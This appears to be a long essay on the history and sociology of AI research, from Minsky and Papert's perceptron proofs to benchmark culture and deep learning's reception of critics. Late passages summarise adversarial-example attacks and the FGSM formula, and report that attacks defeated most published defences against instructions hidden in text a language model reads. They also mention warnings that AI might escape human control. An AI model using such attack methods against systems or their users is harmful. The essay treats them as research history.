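Exclusive-or, the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on, shows what such a unit cannot do. Suppose that two inputs connect directly to the output unit with weights a and b, and that the threshold is t. The unit must then meet four conditions:

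- Both inputs off: the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so t ≥ 0.
- Only the first input on: the unit must fire, so a > t.
- Only the second input on: the unit must fire, so b > t.
- Both inputs on: the unit must stay silent, so a + b ≤ t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

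Adding one unit solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With a = b = 1 and t = 0.5, one active input produces a total of 1, so the output unit fires. Two active inputs produce 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output unit does not fire.

A perceptron can compute exclusive-or if one of its association units takes input from both points. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, which means deciding whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from every point on the grid. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, some units must take input from many hundreds of points on a 100-by-100 grid, and that number grows without limit as the grid gets larger. These requirements defeated the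 purpose of the design, which was to reach a decision by combining many small, local observations. An ordinary computer program could do both tasks with little memory.

The proof about connected figures uses the same reasoning as the one about exclusive-or. Suppose each of a perceptron's association units receives input from only a small area, and a long figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces again. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron's total must be at or below the threshold for the original figure and above it after either change alone, so each change must raise the total. No unit receives input from both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases together. This puts the total even further above the threshold, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

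These theorems covered perceptrons with one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to several layers would be "sterile", and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970. He wrote that people, like simple perceptrons, cannot tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to model human perception. Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simplest perceptron as the final design, when its supporters saw it as a first step. Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that he had considered the results irrelevant because his group was already working with more complicated networks.

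### Why the field took the proof to settle more

Many researchers nevertheless came to believe that *Perceptrons* had shown that neural networks in general were a dead end. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that this reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own funding and authority structure.

The order of events supports him. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its funding in 1966 and turned to symbolic robotics. Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Navy's research office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. The editors of *Computers and Thought*, the main early collection of AI papers, had left out work on neural networks because its progress was "barely discernible".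 *Perceptrons* therefore further weakened a school that had already lost most of its people and money. But its arguments had circulated since the early 1960s, so they may have contributed to those losses before the book was published.

Money was also a motive. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been seeking funds for bigger machines although "they didn't seem to be going anywhere". In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" and said that he and Minsky had thought the other side was wasting funds and research effort. But he maintained that their motivation was mostly scientific, and that more than half of their book reported things perceptrons could do.

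Olazaran sometimes overstates the role of social factors. He assumes that technical superiority results from winning a controversy and never causes the win, so he would find a social explanation whatever had happened. Yet his own interviews include technical explanations. Researchers in the 1960s had tried to train networks with several layers and had found no good method. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. The field had sound reasons to reject the single-layer perceptron but much weaker reasons to abandon networks with more layers, which Minsky and Papert had described as an open question.

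That question stayed open until the mid-1980s, when researchers popularised back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Papert describes one network from this revival that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles. He was unimpressed by how slow this was, but conceded that *Perceptrons* had proved much less than its readers believed. He blamed this misreading on the habit in AI of looking for one mechanism behind all intelligence, which led people to treat a study of what a machine could and could not do as a judgment on the whole approach.

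### Weizenbaum, McCarthy and a moral objection

Joseph Weizenbaum had more standing in the field than Dreyfus. He was a computer scientist at MIT and had written ELIZA, a famous 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some tasks, including psychotherapy, even if they can.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, published "An Unreasonable Book", a hostile review of Joseph Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) complained that the review repeatedly attributed his views to "new left" politics and that it warned readers that a struggle over jobs and tenure at MIT lay behind the book. He called such tactics indecent.

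Weizenbaum also objected that McCarthy had misread him. According to McCarthy, one of the book's main points was that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans. But Weizenbaum had written that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence, at least in principle. He argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns because it would learn from different experiences than a person does. McCarthy also accused him of saying that researchers should give up on problems they had not solved in twenty years, and Weizenbaum replied by quoting a passage from the book in which he had said nearly the opposite.

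McCarthy and Weizenbaum had a substantive disagreement about psychotherapy by machine. McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. Researchers could have tested part of that fear, but much of the exchange was about motives and conduct. After receiving Weizenbaum's reply, McCarthy wrote to Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose memo the book quoted anonymously, to check whether Weizenbaum really had permission to use it.

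Other readers in the field were milder. Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, welcomed the challenge to "sharpen our moral criteria" in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), written for a medical journal. Nobody suppressed the book. McCarthy collected comments on it in a computer directory, later including Weizenbaum's reply, and asked the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) for permission to add a review that Lederberg had sent to the *New York Times*. Weizenbaum also stayed on friendly terms with at least one of the people he criticised. In a later exchange of letters with Feigenbaum and McCorduck in the *New York Review of Books*, he still described Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of symbolic systems, as a friend of more than two decades.

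A better training method vindicated neural networks by showing that *Perceptrons* had been too pessimistic. But Weizenbaum's argument could not be vindicated this way, because no program could show that a computer ought not to do something it does well.

### Why critics had to build something

Philip Agre, who received his doctorate from MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, thought the problem was what the field counted as a result. Agre (1997) recalls that AI researchers valued technical formalisation above every other method and often dismissed philosophy as a failed project. To them, a result was a working system, and an idea was a way to build one. By that standard, a critic who offered no system had contributed nothing, and researchers would assume that the critic had missed some basic point.

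Agre's account also explains why lists of failures had so little effect. Researchers expected any program to prove inadequate eventually and hoped to learn from its failure how to build the next one. In his rebuttal, for example, Papert complained that Dreyfus had taken difficulties that Newell and Simon reported as technical problems with particular programs and declared them obstacles for all possible programs.

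Agre therefore spent several years trying to reform AI from within, bringing ideas from philosophy, literary theory and anthropology into his technical work. With David Chapman, another MIT student, he built Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to its immediate situation without first making a detailed plan. The program turned an objection close to Dreyfus's, that skilled action does not depend on explicit rules and representations, into something other researchers could run and copy. They could accept a working program more easily, but they could also borrow its technique and ignore the philosophy behind it, which would be selective absorption. Agre came to think that the idea of offering an "alternative" to an existing technical practice was mostly misleading.

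Agre described laboratories that tolerated some dissent. A foundation that existed to support military research paid for his first five years of graduate study, and it knowingly gave fellowships to several students who opposed militarism. MIT let students it considered clever follow odd interests, and Agre read a great deal of philosophy on a technical salary. He also explained the harsh replies to critics sympathetically. Critics from the humanities often describe habits that people reproduce without noticing, and engineers unused to this kind of explanation may hear an accusation of deliberate wrongdoing. This is one person's memoir, and Agre warned about the risks of writing one, but he had seen the field as both a practitioner and a critic.

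### The years when neural networks were out of favour

After 1969 a few people kept working on neural networks, mostly as individuals and often in neuroscience or psychology. Olazaran found that this work stayed relatively stronger in Europe than in the United States. The American Stephen Grossberg later wrote that he had met "intellectual indifference and political hostility" from Minsky and Papert while he was a professor at MIT between 1967 and 1975. Minsky and Papert were also at MIT, so Grossberg was not strictly excluded, but the main symbolic AI laboratories had the best access to large computers and military funding.

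Students also had little chance to learn about neural networks. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reviewed old AI textbooks and found that a multi-volume survey from the early 1980s covered vision and learning almost entirely through symbolic methods. It mentioned perceptrons as a tool for pattern recognition and contained one sentence on gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error now used to train nearly all deep learning models.

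Neural networks revived in the 1980s but did not become dominant. A 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark treated them as one of three main approaches to AI, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. By then they had different rivals, because other methods based on probability and statistics had spread through machine learning after funders pushed the field towards benchmarks. These methods competed with neural networks on the same tests.

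Strong benchmark results did not guarantee a neural network paper a fair hearing from reviewers. In 2012 Yann LeCun, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, withdrew a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The paper described a network that labelled every part of a photograph and reported record accuracy on two standard datasets. LeCun wrote to one of the organisers that the reviews were so poor he did not know how to answer them without insulting the reviewers. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper that year, and AlexNet, another neural network, won the ImageNet contest a few months later. Conferences reject many good papers, so this case alone cannot establish a general bias.

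### Did being outsiders make the winners more open?

Deep learning researchers had seen their own work dismissed, so they might be expected to give critics a better hearing, and they did make peer review more open. Their conference, ICLR, posted submissions and reviews online, where anyone could read and comment on them. That makes an unfair review easier to expose, but the reviewers still decide what counts as a good paper.

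The symbolic researchers had once been outsiders, but that did not make their replies to Dreyfus or Rosenblatt any gentler. Agre describes the founders of AI as rebels against behaviourism, the school of psychology that refused to discuss mental processes, and Minsky had worked on neural networks before he turned against them. Papert thought the neural network researchers of the 1980s were no more open to criticism, and accused them of resisting his and Minsky's analysis of which tasks suit which networks. He was not neutral, since they were overturning the conclusion that had made his book famous.

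Competition for funds and the demand for working systems explain more of the hostility in these disputes than either side's memory of past treatment. Deep learning researchers had reason to discount critics once they were vindicated, since respected experts had told them for decades that their approach would fail. But symbolic AI's defenders were already scornful when they had little vindication to point to. Papert wrote his rebuttal of Dreyfus in January 1968, just after the deadline for Simon's forecasts had passed without a computer chess champion.

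The pioneers of deep learning disagreed about the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all kept working on neural networks when the approach was unpopular, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award for making it work. Hinton and Bengio later warned publicly that AI might escape human control, while LeCun dismissed the fear.

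## Did the victory of deep learning narrow machine learning research?

Most of machine learning had adopted deep learning, the approach Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had kept alive, by the time the three were disagreeing in public about the risks of AI. Koch and Peterson argue that the field had become an epistemic monoculture, in which one approach and one standard of success had crowded out the others. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop can bring large harvests but reduce variety. Their evidence comes from archives, 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and a count of about 90,000 papers. If they are right, critics of deep learning may struggle to have their objections considered even if nobody wants to silence them.

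### How accuracy became the test

Koch and Peterson trace the monoculture to the loosely supervised grants of the symbolic AI years. The main funder was DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its managers often lacked the expertise to evaluate the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers judged progress at meetings partly by the speakers' body language and perspiration.

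In 1985 a DARPA manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would write programs to transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. At the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams entered the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

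Benchmarks at first helped outsiders. A team with a better score no longer had to convince the leaders of a rival school that its theory of intelligence was correct. The makers of AlexNet had such a test in 2012, which Rosenblatt had lacked in the 1960s.

For about 20 years, benchmarks coexisted with a variety of methods. Researchers favoured decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, then support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible gap, and then models based on probability. These methods were about equally accurate, so researchers could choose between them on other grounds, such as how easy they were to interpret. Papers often included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables that compare accuracy alone have since largely replaced those graphs.

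### Why deep learning pulled ahead

AlexNet had almost the same design as LeNet, a network LeCun had built in 1989. LeNet had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while AlexNet had eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters. AlexNet's makers trained it on graphics processors, chips developed for video games that perform many calculations at once. Other kinds of model could not make such good use of these chips or of very large datasets. From then on, researchers could dependably raise a benchmark score by building a bigger network.

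Koch and Peterson searched papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five machine learning approaches. The number of papers on neural networks began rising sharply in 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level. Because the whole field was growing fast, the other approaches' share of papers shrank. This suggests that established work on them continued but attracted few of the field's newcomers. However, a keyword search is a crude measure, since a paper may mention a method only to compare it with another.

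The need for data and computing power also gave large companies more control over the field. Google founded a deep learning laboratory in 2011 and Facebook followed in 2013. By 2022 the US government was spending more than $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, but intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable. François Chollet, who helped build Google's deep learning software, expected the field to look for new directions only when the current approach had "run out of steam".

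These interviews explain why companies preferred scaling, but they cannot show what the field would have done with different funders. A field can also become narrow without benchmarks. Symbolic AI dominated for decades without them, and its leaders controlled most of the funding. Benchmarks mainly changed which arguments could defeat the dominant approach.

### What a single score leaves out

In the simplest case, a benchmark score is the share of test cases that a model gets wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when that share is a good estimate of the model's error rate on new cases. It is enough that three conditions hold:

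- The model's makers did not use the test cases to build it.
- The test cases are independent samples from the same source as the new cases.
- There are enough test cases to make chance errors small.

Many safety critics doubt the second condition. They worry about situations that differ from the test, such as an attacker tampering with the input or a user asking for something no one anticipated. A better score on the original test does not resolve that worry, because the test does not measure performance on cases from another source.

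An average can also hide a serious failure when all three conditions hold. Suppose a test has 10,000 medical images, 100 of which come from patients with a rare condition. Model A makes errors on 2 percent of the ordinary images and 40 percent of the rare ones, for a total of 238 errors (198 + 40), or 2.38 percent. Model B makes errors on 2.5 percent of both kinds, or 250 in total. Model A ranks first, although its error rate on images from patients with the rare condition is 16 times Model B's.

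A critic could solve this problem by asking for a separate score for rare cases. It is harder to turn other objections into a score, such as that no one can explain how the model reaches its answers, or that nobody should build it at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the phrase "iron rule" for the expectation that a new method must beat the best existing score. A critic without a better score has little to offer reviewers who apply this rule. Koch and Peterson add that formal theory and peer review, which can weigh several qualities at once, lost influence because benchmarks were faster. For instance, when the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy in a 2017 speech, LeCun replied that it made no sense to drop methods that worked just because theory had not caught up.

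Critics of benchmarks have still been able to publish. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss flaws in benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It concludes that the culture and commercial pressures around benchmarks often put top scores ahead of wider social concerns. The review does not automatically count papers that propose new benchmarks as criticism, because many of these accept the assumptions behind the old ones. This looks more like selective absorption than suppression, since researchers often respond to a flawed test by building another.

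### What influential papers value

If researchers judge each other mainly by accuracy, their papers should reflect this. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined 100 of the most-cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, labelled ten papers together until everyone agreed, and then labelled the full set, adding other values at both stages.

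To check their consistency, pairs of researchers labelled 40 percent of the papers twice. They agreed on 87 percent of their decisions about individual values. Corrected for chance, their agreement on which values each paper contained was only moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What the paper did | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance, such as accuracy | 96% |
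| Valued generalization, meaning good results on new data or tasks | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Mentioned a need in society | 32% |
| Mentioned any possible harm | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15 percent of the papers that praised efficiency presented low resource needs as a benefit, and many others praised it because it allowed researchers to train larger models. The papers seldom criticised the datasets, methods or goals of earlier work.

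The percentages do not show that deep learning caused this neglect. They combine papers from 2018 and 2019 with papers from 2008 and 2009, before deep learning took over, so the neglect may have begun earlier. Conference papers are also short, and an author who worries about misuse may leave it out to make room for results. That explanation is less convincing for the papers on identifying people in images or swapping faces in videos, which did not mention the well-known risks of surveillance and faked footage.

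Concern for ethics and society may be more common outside the most-cited papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) builds on this work with a list of ten popular values that three researchers drew from 100 abstracts. One covers fairness, bias, privacy and ethics, and another covers effects on society. Computer scientists do write about these concerns, even if the papers that shaped machine learning hardly mentioned them.

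### Topics and the role of companies

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured how diverse the topics of AI research are. They collected 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. They picked out the papers on AI and used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together into topics. They counted research as more diverse if its papers were spread more evenly across topics and if those topics had less in common.

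They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing in recent years, even though 60 percent of the AI papers in their data appeared after 2018. This is weaker than a finding that the field had shrunk to a few topics. It also does not contradict Koch and Peterson's evidence about methods, because researchers can apply one method to many topics.

Papers on symbolic methods became a smaller share of the total, while papers on images and language became a larger share. But some of the topics that grew were close to the critics' concerns. Security topics grew from the mid-2010s, partly because of interest in adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Topics about AI's place in society, including ethics, also grew. As the range of methods narrowed, researchers paid more attention to some of deep learning's weaknesses.

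Klinger and colleagues found that research involving companies tended to cover a narrower range of topics than university research and to be more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need large amounts of data and computing power. They did relatively less work on other methods, on the social and ethical implications of AI, and on applications in health.

The companies' share of influential work has also grown. In Birhane and colleagues' sample, the share of papers with an author employed by a company rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent in 2018 and 2019. The share with either a company author or company funding nearly doubled to 79 percent, almost level with the 81 percent that had ties to a university. Koch and Peterson, citing a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, write that industry researchers consistently produce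 the top benchmark results.

Universities have since found it harder to compete at the frontier. Koch and Peterson put the cost of training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, at between $1 million and $2 million, already far more than most academics could afford. Meta let anyone download its models, which gave academics something powerful to study, but Meta still decided what to build. Companies may also pressure their own staff, but they can shape the field's agenda just by choosing which research to fund.

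### Forgetting old papers

A field with one dominant method might also lose touch with its past. Researchers have tested this by measuring how old the papers in reference lists are. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, define the mean citation age of a paper x that cites N earlier papers y₁ to y_N as

mean citation age = (1/N) × Σ (year of x − year of yᵢ).

Wahle and colleagues measured how old cited works were, on average, when the papers citing them were published. Their samples came from 20 fields and several branches of computer science, covering 1980 to 2023. The average age was 9.63 years in machine learning, 11.52 in mathematics and 14.90 in history. Medicine's average was slightly lower than machine learning's, at 9.47, so a low average does not by itself indicate a monoculture.

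The decline in citations to older work is more striking. Wahle and colleagues found that the share of machine learning citations going to papers more than ten years old had fallen by 5.5 percent from its peak. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, it had fallen by 12.8 percent. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, found a larger drop in about 71,500 language-processing papers, from about 30 percent of citations in 2014 to 17.5 percent in 2021. They attribute the drop largely to the rise of deep learning, and the timing fits.

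Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, confirm the trend but see it as a sign of rapid progress. They studied about 300,000 papers posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022. Over that period, the mean citation age fell from 10.91 to 7.61 years in machine learning but rose from 12.95 to 14.23 in the study of algorithms and data structures. They attribute this to knowledge going out of date sooner in fast-moving fields. For example, researchers had long scored computer-generated text with formulas from the early 2000s, but switched quickly when much better ones appeared in the late 2010s.

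A field's growth alone can also make its reference lists younger, because more of the available papers are recent. If authors chose references at random from everything their field had published in the previous 20 years, the average reference would be 10.5 years old in a field with constant output and about 3.5 years old in one whose output grew by 40 percent a year. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the number of machine learning papers grew from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, or about 39 percent a year.

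Wahle and colleagues argue that growth is not the main cause. They divided mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers and still found a decline. But this doesn't rule out growth as the main cause, because the adjusted figure can fall through growth alone. If citation age stayed at ten years while a field grew from 1,000 to 10,000 papers, the adjusted figure would drop by a quarter. Their better evidence is that growth has not always had the same effect. In computer science, years with more papers tended to have older citations between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) but younger ones between 2010 and 2020 (−0.54), so something besides the number of papers must have changed.

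Researchers forget papers quickly even though the central method has hardly changed. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, revisited LeNet and concluded that "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level". Researchers still build layers of artificial neurons and train them with back-propagation. The papers that go out of date are mostly those reporting the latest improvement to that method, which loses its value when someone else gets a higher score on the same test. The method itself survives in textbooks and software, so people can use it without citing the papers that introduced it. A few classics can also stay at the top of the citation rankings while the average reference becomes more recent, which would fit what Chu and Evans found in other large fields.

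This pattern could lead researchers to overlook criticism that still applies. Most warnings describe a flaw in a particular model, and readers may assume that a newer model no longer has it. Sometimes they will be right, but if the flaw comes from a method both models share, the warning still applies after people have stopped reading it. Citation ages cannot show how often this happens, because they do not distinguish papers that have been superseded from those that have been overlooked.

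### The costs and benefits of one design

The transformer made the field even more uniform. Researchers developed it for translation but soon used it for images, speech and protein structures. In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) ask whether this unification is good for machine learning. They reject a common analogy with physics, where one theory can explain many phenomena. Nobody knows whether a transformer handles language and images by a shared mechanism or by separate ones.

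They see clearer benefits in sharing tools. Researchers who work on images can now borrow techniques from papers about language. If developers release their models openly, many people can inspect the same design for weaknesses or bias. A common design should help safety researchers too, since a method for examining one transformer may work on others.

The main drawback of deep learning's dominance is that it makes switching to another approach harder. Researchers have spent years writing software for neural networks and learning how to train them, so someone who tries a different approach starts with worse tools and fewer colleagues. Even if the new approach is sound, its first results will probably look poor. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that deep learning got this head start partly by chance, because it suited chips that already existed.

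In metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two things are, a decade of apparent gains nearly vanished when researchers accounted for the greater computing power behind the newer methods. Transformers also seemed to have overtaken an older type of network at recognising images, but the older type became competitive again when researchers gave it some of the same engineering improvements. Both cases suggest that researchers can credit a new design with gains that came from more computing power or better engineering.

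Uniformity also removes a useful check, because scientists trust a result more when several different methods lead to it. Klinger and colleagues make a related point about resilience, comparing AI to the car industry's long dependence on the combustion engine. If people discover a serious defect in the dominant technology, they need an alternative to switch to. A warning that deep learning is unsafe is therefore much harder to act on when nobody has maintained a workable alternative.

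### Did deep learning earn its position?

Defenders of the field can reply that deep learning won fairly. Rival methods scored worse on the same tests, and researchers had no duty to keep working on them. On this view, the field narrowed because researchers had good reason to reject the alternatives.

The record since 2012 supports much of this reply. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to the 2024 Nobel Prize to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis for models that predict protein structures. These models had far outperformed all earlier methods on a benchmark that biologists had run since 1994. Deep learning systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture brought AI closer to its founders' goal of general intelligence than decades of freer exploration had.

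The contest was arguably unequal, because no other approach has received anything like the money and effort spent on deep learning. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that only a comparable investment in the alternatives could show whether they would do better. They are right, but the same is true of any neglected method, including bad ones. Their strongest examples compare one neural network with another, so they show that researchers may have chosen the wrong network, but not that an approach without neural networks could have matched deep learning's achievements.

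The reply is therefore a good answer to critics who said that deep learning would not work, but not to those who say it is unsafe, since a system can become more capable without becoming easier to understand or control. If its goals are wrong, greater ability makes it more dangerous. Protein predictions were also easier to test than many claims in safety research. Biologists could compare each predicted structure with one measured in the laboratory, but nobody can yet test predictions about how a far more capable system will behave by observing that system.

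## How has deep learning received critics of its methods?

By 2017, critics of deep learning rarely disputed that it worked. They asked whether researchers knew why it worked, how easily it failed, and what it would never be able to do. These questions don't depend on guesses about the goals of future systems, and researchers could test most of them on existing models. If a field built around benchmarks can absorb any safety criticism, it should be able to absorb criticism of this kind.

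### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS, gave an award to Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, for a paper they had published ten years earlier. Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in his acceptance speech. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was accusing the field of relying more and more on tricks that work well but are poorly understood. Rahimi found this tolerable in a photo-sharing app, but not in systems that affect health care and elections.

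One example was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a network and speeds up training. The usual explanation was that it reduces "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Rahimi asked for evidence for this explanation, and there was very little.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He pointed out that people built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. For more than ten years, he wrote, the field had preferred methods guaranteed to reach the best solution, although neural networks worked well in practice. Training a neural network has no such guarantee, because a method that always moves towards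 lower error can get stuck. LeCun told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining that others didn't.

This was a serious argument, but it answered a demand that Rahimi and Recht had not quite made. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and that they were not asking anyone to slow down. They also corrected one of the speech's three examples of unstable training, which turned out to be a software bug. A change in rounding had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero.

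Within a year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT ran the sort of experiment called for in the speech. They added random noise after the batch normalisation step, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in an ordinary network. The network still trained about as well as one with standard batch normalisation, so the usual explanation could not be right. NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2018.

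The field absorbed only part of Rahimi and Recht's criticism. Studies that explain why a method works became respectable publications. But the two researchers also wanted "because it worked" to be a justification of last resort, and researchers could still publish a method that nobody could explain if it improved a benchmark score.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. These altered pictures, now called adversarial examples, often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data, so the fault was not limited to one badly trained model.

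Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation a year later. Suppose part of a network adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, all the changes push the total in the same direction, and it moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. Their attack applies this idea to a whole network:

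x′ = x + ε × sign(g)

Here x is the original image, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and g measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. In their best-known demonstration, a network labelled the original picture a panda with 58 percent confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

The limit ε also made progress easy to measure. Researchers could choose a value for ε, attack every image in a test set and report the share that a model still classified correctly. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images and scored about 46 percent on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74 percent.

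The contest between attacks on models and defences against them treated critics unusually well. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had recently accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, mostly because the defences hid information that standard attacks use but didn't make the models any harder to fool. ICML gave their paper a best paper award, one of the field's top prizes.

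The weakness remains. Even against the model that set the 2024 record, attacks within the limit succeed on about a quarter of the pictures. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, blur it or write on it, and the scored task did not include such changes. In 2025 Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr wrote that progress had been slow even on the simplified task, and that attacks on language models were harder to define, prevent and evaluate. Later that year Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models, including some against instructions hidden in the text a model reads. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

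This is selective absorption on a large scale. As Kuhn's account would predict, the field turned the warning into a puzzle whose solutions could be scored, and thousands of papers followed. Fully accepting the warning would have meant keeping models out of attackers' reach, but companies have connected language models to email and web browsers. A defender of the field could fairly reply that nobody has found a fix, that users gain a lot from these products, and that companies can limit the damage in other ways, such as by asking a person to approve risky actions.

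### Gary Marcus's predictions

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten limits of deep learning, several of them specific enough to check. He asked whether its progress was about to stall, and recommended combining it with other methods, particularly ones that manipulate symbols, rather than abandoning it.

| Marcus's claim in 2018 | How it looks in late 2026 |
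|---|---|
| Deep learning has no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Wrong. Chatbots can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition |
| It cannot capture the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary", or draw the inferences that follow | Wrong. Models handle such sentences routinely and can follow far longer chains of reasoning, including mathematical proofs |
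| It needs far more data than a person does | Right about training, which uses trillions of words, but a trained model can often pick up a new task from a few examples |
| People cannot see how it reaches its answers | Still largely right, although researchers can now trace parts of the computation |
| People cannot fully trust its answers | Still right, given the failures that Bengio and colleagues listed in February 2026 |
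| It needs help from other methods to reach general intelligence | Disputed. Many systems now run ordinary programs or check proofs with formal software, but a neural network usually writes the program or the proof |

Marcus was mostly wrong about what deep learning could learn to do. Like Dreyfus, he took the failures of the systems he knew as evidence about much larger ones. His claims about how far people could understand and rely on deep learning mostly held up, and those claims matter more for safety.

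Some of the replies in 2018 were substantive. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, complained that Marcus had barely addressed what deep learning had achieved, and Marcus answered him and others in a follow-up essay. The best rebuttal came later, when models did what Marcus had said they could not. The field therefore had good reason to reject his claims about language and reasoning. His complaints about transparency and reliability were better received because many researchers were already working on those problems, but they did not persuade companies to wait for a solution.

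### Founders who doubt language models

LeCun, who defended the field against Rahimi, has since become one of its best-known dissenters. He left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models" meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

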